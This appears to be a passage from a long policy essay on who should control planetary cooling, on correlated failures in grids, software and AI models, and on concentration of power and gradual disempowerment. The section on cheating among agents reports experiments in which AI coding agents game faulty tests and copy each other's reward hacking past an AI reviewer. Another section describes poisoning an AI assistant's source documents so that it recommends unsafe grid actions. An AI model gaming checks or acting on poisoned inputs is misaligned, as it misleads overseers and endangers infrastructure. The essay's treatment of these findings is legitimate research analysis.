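Engineers often set targets by default, because someone has to enter one before a simulation will run. The GLENS simulations used the temperatures of 2020 as their target. McLaren and Corry (2021), in *Clash of Geofutures and the Remaking of Planetary Order*, point out that such modelling is easier when researchers assume a single global planner. This assumption doesn't address who that planner would be.

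Engineers are worth involving because they know which combinations of temperature and rainfall a controller can reach, but this knowledge doesn't tell them whose harvest should matter more. A target in a simulation binds nobody, but a government in a hurry might adopt the one that researchers had tested most, so it would help if researchers routinely tested several.

Some entrepreneurs claim a right to act because governments have failed. Luke Iseman, a co-founder of Make Sunsets, said in Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* that nobody had asked him whether he wanted runaway climate change, and "we shouldn’t have to ask permission to try to fix it". The people who caused the warming never asked for permission, but the same argument would entitle anyone who disliked the cooling to undo it without asking.

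A company can avoid this objection by working only for governments, as Stardust hopes to do. The government would then set the target. Whether the target was legitimate would depend on which government it was and whom it had consulted.

### States, alone and together

A single government has a better claim to set the target than a company does, especially if its citizens can vote it out. The strongest case is self-defence. A hot, poor country that had emitted very little could argue that it need not wait for the rest of the world while its people died in heatwaves.

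The objection is that a government answers only to its own citizens, while the aerosols would affect everyone. Its motives might also have little to do with reducing heat. Horton (2026) argues in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics* that a country might deploy aerosols partly to display its power, and that this would make larger programmes more likely. A government could answer these doubts by consulting other countries and compensating those it harmed. But the two countries best able to act alone, the United States and China, are also the largest emitters, so the argument from self-defence is weak for them.

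Groups of states could include more of the people affected without waiting for every government to agree. In slides on climate clubs, Kevin Wagner suggests that members could pool money for open research, keep that research separate from deployment and agree on common procedures. A club is still a minority deciding for a majority, and although outsiders might be able to join later, the founders would already have written the rules.

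Larger clubs may also be harder to hold together. Andreoni modelled more than 1,800 possible coalitions, with different preferences and rules for deployment, and found trade-offs between a coalition's effectiveness and its stability.

### A world body, a lottery or a machine

A world body could give every government a voice, which fits the principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. But its voting rule would be hard to justify. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. In the Security Council, five countries have a veto.

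Requiring consensus can also block decisions. In November 2026 the UN climate conference in Antalya ended without its main decision because the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that didn't mention fossil fuels. Supporters of a world body can answer that it needn't start by setting a target temperature. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) recommends independent monitoring of who is doing what in the atmosphere, which would help both countries that want cooling and those that oppose it.

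A citizens' assembly would replace diplomats with people chosen by lottery, who would hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. These members don't have to win elections or defend a ministry. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair helped prepare the 2018 referendum on abortion. For the 2021 climate summit, organisers recruited 100 people from around the world for a Global Assembly.

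A small lottery can easily miss the people with the most to lose. Small island developing states have about 65 million inhabitants, slightly under 1% of the world's population, so a random draw of 100 people would include none of them about 45% of the time. Organisers could reserve seats, but they would then be deciding whose views counted for more. A global assembly would also have no electorate to confirm its recommendations, whereas Ireland's voters had the final say after their assembly. It could still advise governments, and its recommendations might embarrass them.

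An AI system that inferred people's preferences could consider far more opinions than any assembly could. It might read billions of comments in hundreds of languages, question people about the choices that mattered most to them and estimate what those who never answered would want. Even if its estimates were perfect, predicting that people would accept a decision would not give it their consent, just as correctly forecasting an election does not give a polling company the right to appoint the winner.

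People might also mislead such a system. If it averaged the wishes of the countries that want 0, 1 and 2 °C, it would choose 1 °C, but the third country could get its 2 °C by claiming to want 5 °C. Choosing the median would remove that incentive, but like majority voting, this works only when the options fall along a single scale. The system's defenders could reply that it need only advise a world body or an assembly, where it would be useful without having any authority of its own.

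A body that includes the governments of the people affected has the best claim of these candidates to the right to set the target, especially if assemblies and AI systems help it learn what those people want. It is also the slowest, and it could not easily restrain a superpower that ignored it.

### Positions at the end of 2026

Many researchers reject the search for a rightful controller of the planet's temperature. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign holds that today's international institutions cannot govern planetary cooling fairly and effectively. It wants governments to stop public funding for the technology, ban outdoor experiments and refuse patents. Heatmap News reports that hundreds of researchers have signed on.

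In November 2026, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and an international group of co-authors made a detailed legal argument for the campaign's position, which the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises. They start from the duty of states to take care not to cause harm, which includes precaution. Precaution normally means holding back an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. They argue that only full-scale use of planetary cooling could provide that evidence, and that such use would impose those risks. They conclude that states should neither develop the technology nor test it outdoors, though ordinary research on the climate and atmosphere could continue.

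The argument depends heavily on how much smaller studies could reveal. Reflective's roadmap suggests they could reveal a good deal about how well aerosols cool the planet. They may reveal less about regional rainfall. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the politics of geoengineering, attributes part of the uncertainty about regional rainfall to natural variation that no research can remove.

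Critics can also apply precaution to warming itself, since letting the Earth heat up is dangerous too. Wewerinke-Singh answers that cooling would hide the warming and make it easier to keep emitting. Nobody can yet test that prediction. The experts consulted by the Centre for Future Generations consistently paired any defensible use of aerosols with faster emissions cuts.

A ban on climate engineering also sets a target, which is 0 °C of cooling. Its supporters can argue that doing something to other people needs more justification than leaving them alone. This is a reasonable default, but it is less comforting to people in places that are becoming too hot to live in. Those people would also need a say in the ban.

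Advocates of research argue that governments may have to make a decision about the technology even if they dislike it, and should know what it does. Joshua Elliott, whose programme at Renaissance Philanthropy organised the Reykjavik summit, told Heatmap News that the world had "blown past every possible reasonable threshold" for relying on existing climate policy. A more cautious working paper from the UN Environment Programme found in May 2026 that reflecting sunlight is not currently a viable response to climate change, but that continued research under global oversight would be prudent.

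Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues object that more research can't settle disputes that aren't about facts, and that a say in how research is run doesn't replace the power to decide. Some groups that see value in research share part of this concern. *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, an account of the summit by the non-profit DSG, reports that people from the Global South and other vulnerable communities made up a small share of attendees. At a separate meeting on the Arctic that month, participants asked how communities could influence research plans before work began.

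Commercial developers are moving faster than this debate. Stardust is designing a proprietary system that it wants ready by 2030, according to Peterson and Nicholson (2025) in *SRM Governance Horizons*. The newsletter *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* puts the company's total funding at $75 million and reports that it hired the law firm Holland & Knight in early 2025 and lobbied the US Congress for months. Meanwhile, from 2024 to 2026, legislators in many American states introduced bills to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and deployment, as Poulin notes.

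Governments have made the least progress together. Switzerland has led two attempts to pass a resolution on reflecting sunlight at the UN Environment Assembly, and Lazard's collection records that both failed. The first, in 2019, asked for an assessment of the technologies, and the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. The second, in 2024, began as a proposal for a group of experts and failed after African countries and others pressed for the technologies not to be used. Both proposals were about how to study the subject, a much smaller step than agreeing on a temperature.

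## How central control changes the risk of failure

A controller can break down even if everyone accepts its target. Centralising control changes how often breakdowns happen and how much each one shuts down.

Suppose one company's software runs ten factories. If all ten take orders from one server and stop when it crashes, the server is a single point of failure, a part that halts the whole system when it breaks. If each factory runs its own copy of the software and a bug stops every copy on 29 February, that is a correlated failure, in which many parts fail together from the same cause. If one factory burns down and the others stop because they needed its parts, that is a cascade, in which each failed part overloads or disables others.

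A backup server would protect the factories against a crash, but not against the leap-day bug if it ran the same software.

### Ten controllers

Suppose ten regions each have a controller with a 1% chance of failing in any year. The controllers might fail independently, or they might be copies of one program that fail only because of its bugs.

| | Independent | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
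| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail in the same year | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

Identical controllers have more years without any failure than independent ones, but when one fails, they all do. If ten failures do exactly ten times as much harm as one, both arrangements cause the same harm on average.

Harm often grows faster than the number of regions that fail, because a region without power can borrow repair crews and generators only from neighbours that still have power. If ten regions each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and harm is measured as the square of the number of failures, the average harm is about 0.11 a year when the controllers fail independently and 1 when they are identical and fail together. A single central controller would also take down all ten regions at once, so it would have to fail about one-ninth as often as a local controller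 to match the independent ones. That may be possible, since the money for ten control rooms could buy better engineers and equipment for one.

The figure of 10⁻²⁰ is far too low for real controllers, because they always share some vulnerability. If a heatwave or an attack had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of disabling all ten, the yearly chance of total failure would be at least 0.1%.

Even a weak correlation between line failures can raise the risk of cascading blackouts. Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019), in *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, simulated two or three lines failing at once on a model of the Polish grid. They made nearby lines more likely to fail together, as in a storm, with a correlation of at most 0.15 on a scale where 1 means lines always fail together. The risk rose to between 1.5 and 5.8 times its level with independent failures,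 although each line failed just as often.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents an influential model of two such networks. The model pairs each power station with one computer. A power station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

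The model starts by removing some power stations at random. Their computers fail immediately, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those fail too, along with the power stations that depended on them. This breaks up the power network further, and failures keep spreading between the two networks until nothing more fails.

Let k be the average number of links at each point in a randomly connected network, and p the share of points that survive the initial damage. A single network keeps a large working cluster as long as

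p × k > 1

For two networks that depend on each other, the condition is

p × k > 2.4554

With four links per point, a single network can lose up to 75% of its points before it falls apart, but a pair of networks that depend on each other can lose only 39%. The pair also collapses abruptly, while a single network shrinks gradually. When losses are just below 39%, about 31% of each network in the pair still works, and just above 39% almost nothing does.

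The model's assumptions are severe. Nothing has a backup, and a power station outside the main cluster stops even if it could still supply the town next to it. The model also leaves out anything useful the computers do, such as detecting an overloaded line, so it includes the harm from connecting the networks but none of the benefit.

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) included the benefit of connecting a power grid to a communications network. The researchers linked a model of the Polish grid to a network that could detect overloads and adjust supply and demand, then knocked out 5% of the grid's points at random. The more of the grid they connected, the more demand it could still serve. This held both when the communications equipment had batteries and when it tended to fail wherever the power did.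 Connections did harm only when the researchers made generators and customers disconnect as soon as their communications failed.

The risk from central control depends heavily on what a power station does when it loses contact with its controller. If the station keeps running on its own, being connected is mostly a benefit.

Links between two grids can also reduce the risk of failure, up to a point. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models networks in which an overloaded point sheds its load onto its neighbours. Adding some links between two networks made a cascade through more than half of one network 70% less likely, because the other network could absorb part of the load. With too many links, such cascades became more likely again, and the largest cascades across both networks grew.

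In a planetary system, stockpiles and slow responses would stop some failures from spreading. Aerosol particles can stay in the stratosphere for a few years, so a fuel shortage that grounded the aircraft that release them for two weeks would have little effect on the temperature. A power station with a month's supply of coal can outlast a short port closure. The links between electricity and computing are more dangerous because a failure in one can reach the other within seconds.

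### North America, August 2003

The largest blackout in North American history spread from Ohio to Michigan, then to Ontario and New York, as Brummitt and colleagues recount. It affected about 50 million people. A joint US–Canadian task force found that alarm software had failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, so its operators didn't realise that they were losing lines that had sagged into overgrown trees. The regional coordinator, MISO, lacked a clear view of the grid because its monitoring tools weren't working properly.

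The uncontrolled cascade began about an hour after the first of FirstEnergy's major lines touched a tree. The task force judged that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the blackout, which disconnected more than 60,000 MW of demand.

More central monitoring and clear authority to cut off some customers early would have helped. But a central operator would have needed tools that didn't fail when the utility's did.

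### Virginia, July 2024

On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic switches at each end tried three times to put the line back into service, so the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds. No dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but data centres using about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids.

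Many of the data centres had controls that switched them to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and kept them there until someone reconnected them by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand stayed off the grid for hours. The rule protected each site's computers, but no one had planned for so many sites to follow it at once. The failures were correlated even though the sites had different owners and no central controller.

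A larger disconnection followed on 22 July 2026. PJM reports that a line failure caused data centres using 2,970 MW to disconnect. The voltage rose because less power was flowing, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect, so a correlated failure had started a cascade. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

Central control limited the damage in 2026, and more central rules could have prevented much of it. PJM would only need to require data centres to tolerate brief dips, not run them. Six days before the 2026 event, federal regulators ordered NERC to start writing binding standards, but its rules on tolerating dips are not due until 2027. If those rules led every site to use the same threshold and delay, a slightly deeper dip could still disconnect them all at once, which staggered settings would avoid.

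### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty update that made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. A checking program should have caught the fault but had a bug. CrowdStrike released the update partly because it trusted that program and because earlier updates had worked, according to the same article.

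CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* says that computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they didn't use the file. Recovery took days. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that about 99% of the Windows machines were back online by 29 July.

Less central control would have helped when CrowdStrike released its faulty Falcon update. The company's fixes included releasing such updates in stages and giving customers control over them, according to Cybersecurity News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* (2024). If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 80,000 would have failed instead of 8 million. However, a staged release makes most customers wait longer for the newest protection.

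### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power because the voltage rose too high. Power stations can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. But they disconnect to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high. They then stop absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more power stations disconnect.

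According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, Spain lost about 2,000 MW of generation in three steps between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic systems cut off customers, but this couldn't stop a blackout caused by high voltage.

Much of the equipment that should have held the voltage down did too little. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Operators had to switch on Spain's shunt reactors (coils that lower voltage) by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. They had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and had no time to reconnect them, according to Power Magazine. Many protection settings also broke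 the rules or didn't suit the grid.

No operator could have handled this cascade by hand in 24 seconds, so a more powerful control room would have helped little. Faster automatic control at each site would have helped, and so would better central rules for how to set it. The panel's recommendations include better voltage control and closer coordination.

Separation from France limited the damage, with no noticeable disturbance in the rest of Europe. It didn't protect Portugal, where no generators had disconnected before 12:33:18. The country lost all 5,900 MW of its demand and took 12 hours to restore it, Digital Substation reports.

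Of these failures, only the CrowdStrike outage came mainly from too much central control. In the 2003 blackout, operators could not see enough of the grid. In Virginia and Spain, separately owned equipment followed settings that did not work for the grid as a whole.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

AI can make failures correlated in ways buyers can't easily see. Two utilities might hire different contractors and buy different products that run on the same language model. In *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that a problem in a shared AI supply chain can create a common risk for organisations that are otherwise independent.

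Choosing different models helps less than it might seem to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. Had their errors been independent, Kohli would have expected fewer than one such case. The number of independent votes in a panel is roughly

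k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth only 2.6.

Checking models in pairs can understate the risk that all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong (5.2%), more than twice the share Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs. The estimate is rough because it rests on few problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure by every model.

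Better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Correlated errors also limit how well one AI can check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

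p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both shares are 10%, two independent models accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a ρ of 0.36, the figure is 4.2%, and with a ρ of 0.26 it is 3.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those correlations from the models' internal activity. The higher figure is for pairs from the same model family and the lower is for pairs from different families. Mixing families reduced actual shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and increased them slightly when the team used another way of reading the models. Both models' accuracy mattered as well as their variety, so a less accurate model from another supplier may be a poor checker.

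All these experiments used questions with written answers. In a grid, sensors could reveal some shared mistakes within seconds, whereas a shared mistake about how aerosols affect rainfall might go unnoticed for decades.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Separate controllers can also become more alike by learning from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents wrote programs for tasks that each included a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

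When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. On the first task, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

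In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but cheating still spread, and 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better and held cheating in the networks to 12%.

The agents' behavior depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it encountered an accepted cheat. Mixing models could therefore stop bad behavior from spreading through a whole network, though it does less to prevent shared factual errors. The task also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

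Vaid tested only programming and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of work. But purchasing agents that read each other's records could plausibly learn that exaggerating a shortage gets an order approved.

### Cyberattack as a shared cause

Attackers, unlike storms, choose their targets, and a widely used controller is more attractive to them. Sharing a controller can therefore make an attack more likely as well as more damaging. Suppose an attack costs $5 million to prepare and a criminal group can extort $1 million from each operator it disables. If ten operators use ten unrelated systems, attacking any one of them would lose the group $4 million. If all ten share one system, a single attack could bring in $10 million.

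An attacker may be able to harm a grid without breaking into it. Thapa and colleagues describe an operator whose AI assistant relies on outside documents and model updates. If an attacker corrupts one of these, the assistant may recommend an unsafe action that looks reasonable, and the operator may accept it when short of time. Every other company using the same source could get similar advice.

A large supplier can also be safer than ten small ones, because it can afford a better security team and fix a flaw for all its customers at once. AI can also help defenders. US officials use it to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

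### Distributed control and its costs

Engineers can reduce these risks by leaving fast decisions to local controllers and having the centre send only limited guidance, as grids already do to control frequency. A local controller can also reject instructions outside a safe range and keep running if it loses contact with the centre. Thapa and colleagues recommend similar limits on AI systems in critical infrastructure, including restricted permissions, human approval and a way to undo changes.

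Local controllers miss savings that depend on knowing others' costs. In the earlier example of two companies cutting emissions, splitting the cuts equally cost 12.5% more than the best plan, though a shared price removed the extra cost.

Engineers can also design a grid to split into islands, regions that disconnect from a failing neighbour and keep running. Each island needs its own reserve. If the largest power station in each of two regions produces 500 MW, the connected regions can share 500 MW of reserve, which is enough unless both stations fail at once. Once separated, each region needs 500 MW to cover the loss of its largest station.

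Permanent separation would cost more. If power costs $30 per megawatt-hour in one region and $40 in the other, every 100 MW that can't cross the border adds $1,000 an hour to the cost of supply. Permanent separation would also give up the help from neighbours that Brummitt and colleagues found. The better design is to keep regions connected in normal times and separate them in an emergency, but a separated region still needs working voltage control, which Spain and Portugal lacked.

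Some protection against cascading failures is fairly cheap. Clarfeld and colleagues cite earlier research in which power on the Polish grid was dispatched as if the three riskiest lines had half their real capacity. This greatly reduced the risk of cascades for a modest increase in cost.

Using several suppliers can mean accepting some worse products. In one of Kohli's tests, a vote among nine models was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best model alone. But Chen found that when models were about equally good, a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model. A method that works differently from a language model may be a more independent check than another language model. For example, a conventional power-flow program can check a language model's plan by calculating the flows from physics.

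Grid operators already have to ensure that the loss of any single component won't start a cascade. They could apply the same rule to software suppliers. If a grid has 3,000 MW of reserve and one company's program charges cars at 7 kW each, the program should control no more than about 430,000 charging cars at once. A bigger company would have to divide its customers between independently built systems or pay for more reserve.

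The atmosphere can't be divided into isolated sections like a power grid, so an aerosol programme would need other safeguards. Two teams could build separate controllers, and the operator could investigate whenever their recommended doses differed by more than a set amount. The standard controller adjusts the dose only once a year, which would leave time to investigate. The teams would need to use different climate models, because a flaw in a shared model could lead both controllers to recommend the same wrong dose.

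## Who gains power when control is centralised

Whoever controls a centralised system gains power, even if the system never breaks down. How much they gain depends on which parts they control.

### Decisions, equipment, AI and data

A control system needs someone to make decisions, equipment to carry them out, AI models and computers to do the calculations, and data about the world. One organisation can dominate any one of these while control of the rest remains spread among many organisations.

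PJM, the American grid operator, decides which power stations run but owns none of them. Leasing companies own roughly half of the world's shipping containers, but the shipping lines that rent them decide where they go. In Great Britain, one licensed company carries the readings from most household smart meters, while many suppliers compete to sell the electricity. If firms all rented AI purchasing agents from one AI company, they would still keep their own warehouses and records.

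The remedy for concentrated power depends on which part of the system is concentrated. Breaking up a company that owned every power station would do little to spread control if its successors all rented the same AI model to run the stations.

Patents and trade secrets can create another bottleneck. According to Hiar's *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (2026), Stardust aims to make billions of dollars from its reflective particles. A government that owned the aircraft and chose the dose could still depend on one company for the particles.

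### From dependence to power

Critics of a planetary controller can argue that it would concentrate power step by step. Its owner could grant or withhold electricity, goods and cooling, which people can't do without. Countries that had built their economies around the system could not easily leave, so the owner could demand more from them. Leaving would get harder each year as old power stations closed and the people who knew how to run them retired.

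Suppose a supplier spends $20 million a year providing a country with electricity, and the country could produce the same electricity itself for $50 million. Any price between those figures leaves both better off. If they split the gain equally, the country pays $35 million.

If the country had dismantled its own plants and would have to spend $300 million rebuilding them, interest at 5% would add $15 million a year to the cost of leaving, and the price under an equal split would rise to $42.5 million. If the country could not rebuild at all, and the electricity were worth $100 million a year to it, the price would be $60 million.

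The supplier can get the higher price without threatening anyone. It could also ask for something other than money, such as a vote at the United Nations.

### Gas, satellites and chips

In 2021 Russia supplied over 40% of the European Union's imported gas through pipelines. After invading Ukraine in 2022, it cut off Poland, Bulgaria and several other countries, and later stopped the flow through Nord Stream, the main pipeline to Germany. Wholesale gas prices briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour, compared with about €20 in early 2021.

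Russia's gas cuts did great economic harm, but European governments kept supporting Ukraine. They imported liquefied gas by ship, and their citizens and factories used less gas. By 2023 Russian pipelines supplied only about 8% of the EU's gas imports, and Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years. Europe could switch suppliers because other countries had gas to sell, but customers of a planetary controller might have no other supplier.

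Ukraine has found it hard to replace Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The Ukrainian army came to rely on it after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. That September, Musk refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In March 2025 he wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", though he said he never would. The closest rival, OneWeb, had about 650 satellites at the time, while Starlink had about 7,000.

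Elon Musk, a private citizen, limited where Ukraine's army could attack through his control of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, and Ukraine had no regulator or court to appeal to. Contracts can reduce this kind of power. In 2023 the US Defense Department began paying SpaceX for some of Ukraine's Starlink service, which gave the US government more say over it.

A country that controls the supply of computer chips can restrict a rival's access to them, but the rival can partly work around the restrictions. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. It could do this because the American company Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print their finest features. Chinese companies bought weaker versions, smuggled in some of the restricted chips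 and expanded their own production.

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. After it restricted exports of several of them in April 2025, Ford had to close a car factory for about a week. By November 2025, China and the United States had both suspended some of their restrictions.

The United States and China could each hurt the other, so neither could simply dictate terms. A planetary controller would upset that kind of balance if everyone depended on it and its owner could run it without anyone else's cooperation. In practice the owner would need many people's cooperation, because a government can seize a power station or a port on its own soil, though satellites are much harder to seize.

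### Cooling as a bargaining tool

Control over the climate would give its owner less leverage than these cases might suggest. Russia could stop Poland's gas and keep supplying Hungary, but aerosols spread around the world. An operator that stopped its aerosol flights to punish one country would also warm its own. It could shift the cooling towards one hemisphere, but this would be too crude to target a single country.

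Joint control of supply chains, energy grids and climate engineering would give its owner more power over climate decisions than control of climate engineering alone. The owner could offer cheap electricity and fast deliveries to countries that accepted a temperature target, and withhold both from countries that objected. Separate controllers under separate owners would largely avoid this serious drawback.

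A country can also opt out of a shared power grid more easily than out of climate engineering, because it can pay to build its own power stations but can't avoid a layer of aerosols overhead.

### Musk's sunlight satellites

One company has already proposed combining several of these powers. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX asked American regulators at the end of January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites that would serve as AI data centres. In February, Fortune added that Musk planned to merge his AI company, xAI, with SpaceX to pursue the idea.

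Musk has suggested that such satellites could also control the climate. In November 2025 he wrote that a large constellation could prevent global warming through "tiny adjustments in how much solar energy reached Earth", according to Salon (2026). The Korean daily 경향신문 also covered the post. In August 2026 he wrote that humanity would need satellites "to control temperature" (Ecarma, 2026, *Musk's wild new plan to save the world*).

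SpaceX would then own the satellites, their power supply, their computers and the means to launch replacements, and it already runs Starlink. Euronews' *Elon Musk kozmikus napernyőkkel védené a Földet a globális felmelegedés ellen* (2026) raises the question of who would be allowed to set the world's temperature.

Using satellites to block sunlight is a long way off. According to 张 (2026), in *给地球降温，“太空遮阳伞”可行吗*, an American non-profit that studies sunshades estimates that blocking about 1% of sunlight would cool the Earth by about 1 °C. The Earth's cross-section is about 127 million square kilometres, so 1% is about 1.27 million. If there were a million satellites and half were on the sunlit side at any moment, each of those would have to block about 2.5 square kilometres.

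One design in the non-profit's report would use about 5,000 spinning reflectors, each 40 kilometres across. Together they would weigh nearly 70 million tonnes, about 1,500 times as much as everything people have ever launched into space. An engineer who worked on the report told journalists the project might cost tens of trillions of dollars. The report suggests that work could begin in 20 to 40 years, but the climate scientist Daniele Visioni thinks a sunshade is unlikely this century.

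According to *Ono što se činilo kao SF, sada postaje realnost* (Rudež, 2026), it isn't publicly known whether SpaceX is researching how to shade the Earth. The launches, communications and computing are much closer to reality, and they could give one owner a great deal of power even if the Earth is never shaded.

### Who supplies the AI

The computers behind advanced AI are concentrated in a few countries and companies. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI compiled data on AI supercomputers and estimated that the United States had about 75% of their total computing performance and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80%, up from 40% in 2019. The data covered only a minority of the world's AI computers, so the shares are rough.

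Control of the companies can be even more concentrated. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta but had about 61% of the votes, because some shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it and a non-profit foundation about 26%, but the foundation appoints the board.

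A founder with most of the votes can direct an AI company, but how much the company can demand from its customers depends on how easily they can replace its product. Several companies sell comparable models. A grid operator can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on its own computers, where the developer can't switch it off. Chips are harder to replace because so few companies can make them.

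Customers might still drift towards one supplier. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue that organisations send more and more decisions to whichever person or program handles them most efficiently. They score each option by its usefulness:

U = q/c + ηm

where q is quality, c is cost, m is how well everything else has adapted to that option, and η is how much this adaptation matters. The more people use an option, the larger m becomes, which attracts more people.

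Whether one AI supplier comes to dominate depends heavily on how much customers favour suppliers that already have a large market share. Suppose two suppliers start with half the market each, and one has a quality-to-cost ratio that is 0.2 higher. Each year customers divide their business in proportion to e^U, where U is a supplier's quality-to-cost ratio plus η times its market share the year before. If η is 3, the better supplier has about 95% of the market within ten years. If η is 1, its share levels off at about 60%. Regulators could lower η by requiring common data formats, so that a company could change suppliers without rebuilding its software.

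Shu and Wei would also bar AI systems from making irreversible decisions, directly controlling critical resources such as energy, or expanding their own permissions without outside approval. Shu and Wei offer a proof that people would then stay in control, but it assumes much of its conclusion. The limits also don't restrain the AI's owner, who could hold all three powers and use an obedient system to exercise them.

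### Gradual disempowerment

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes the concentration of power as a systemic risk, which can arise without any AI system misbehaving. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people in general could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover.

One argument is that governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also do so because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does the work, governments and companies have less reason to look after the people it replaces.

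British coal miners once had political influence because the electricity grid depended on their work, but they later lost it. In November 1973 they stopped working overtime, and coal ran so short that from January 1974 the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The miners then voted for a full strike, and the prime minister called an election and lost. By the next national strike, in 1984, the government had built up large stocks of coal, and power stations could burn more oil. The strike failed after a year without causing power cuts. The miners could still vote, but the grid could run without most of them for the length of the strike. A grid and freight system run by AI would need few workers at any time.

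People may be unable to correct this concentration of power by voting or taking their money elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on changing the law, and AI-written news and entertainment could persuade people to accept the change. They think people's loss of influence could become permanent and amount to an existential catastrophe.

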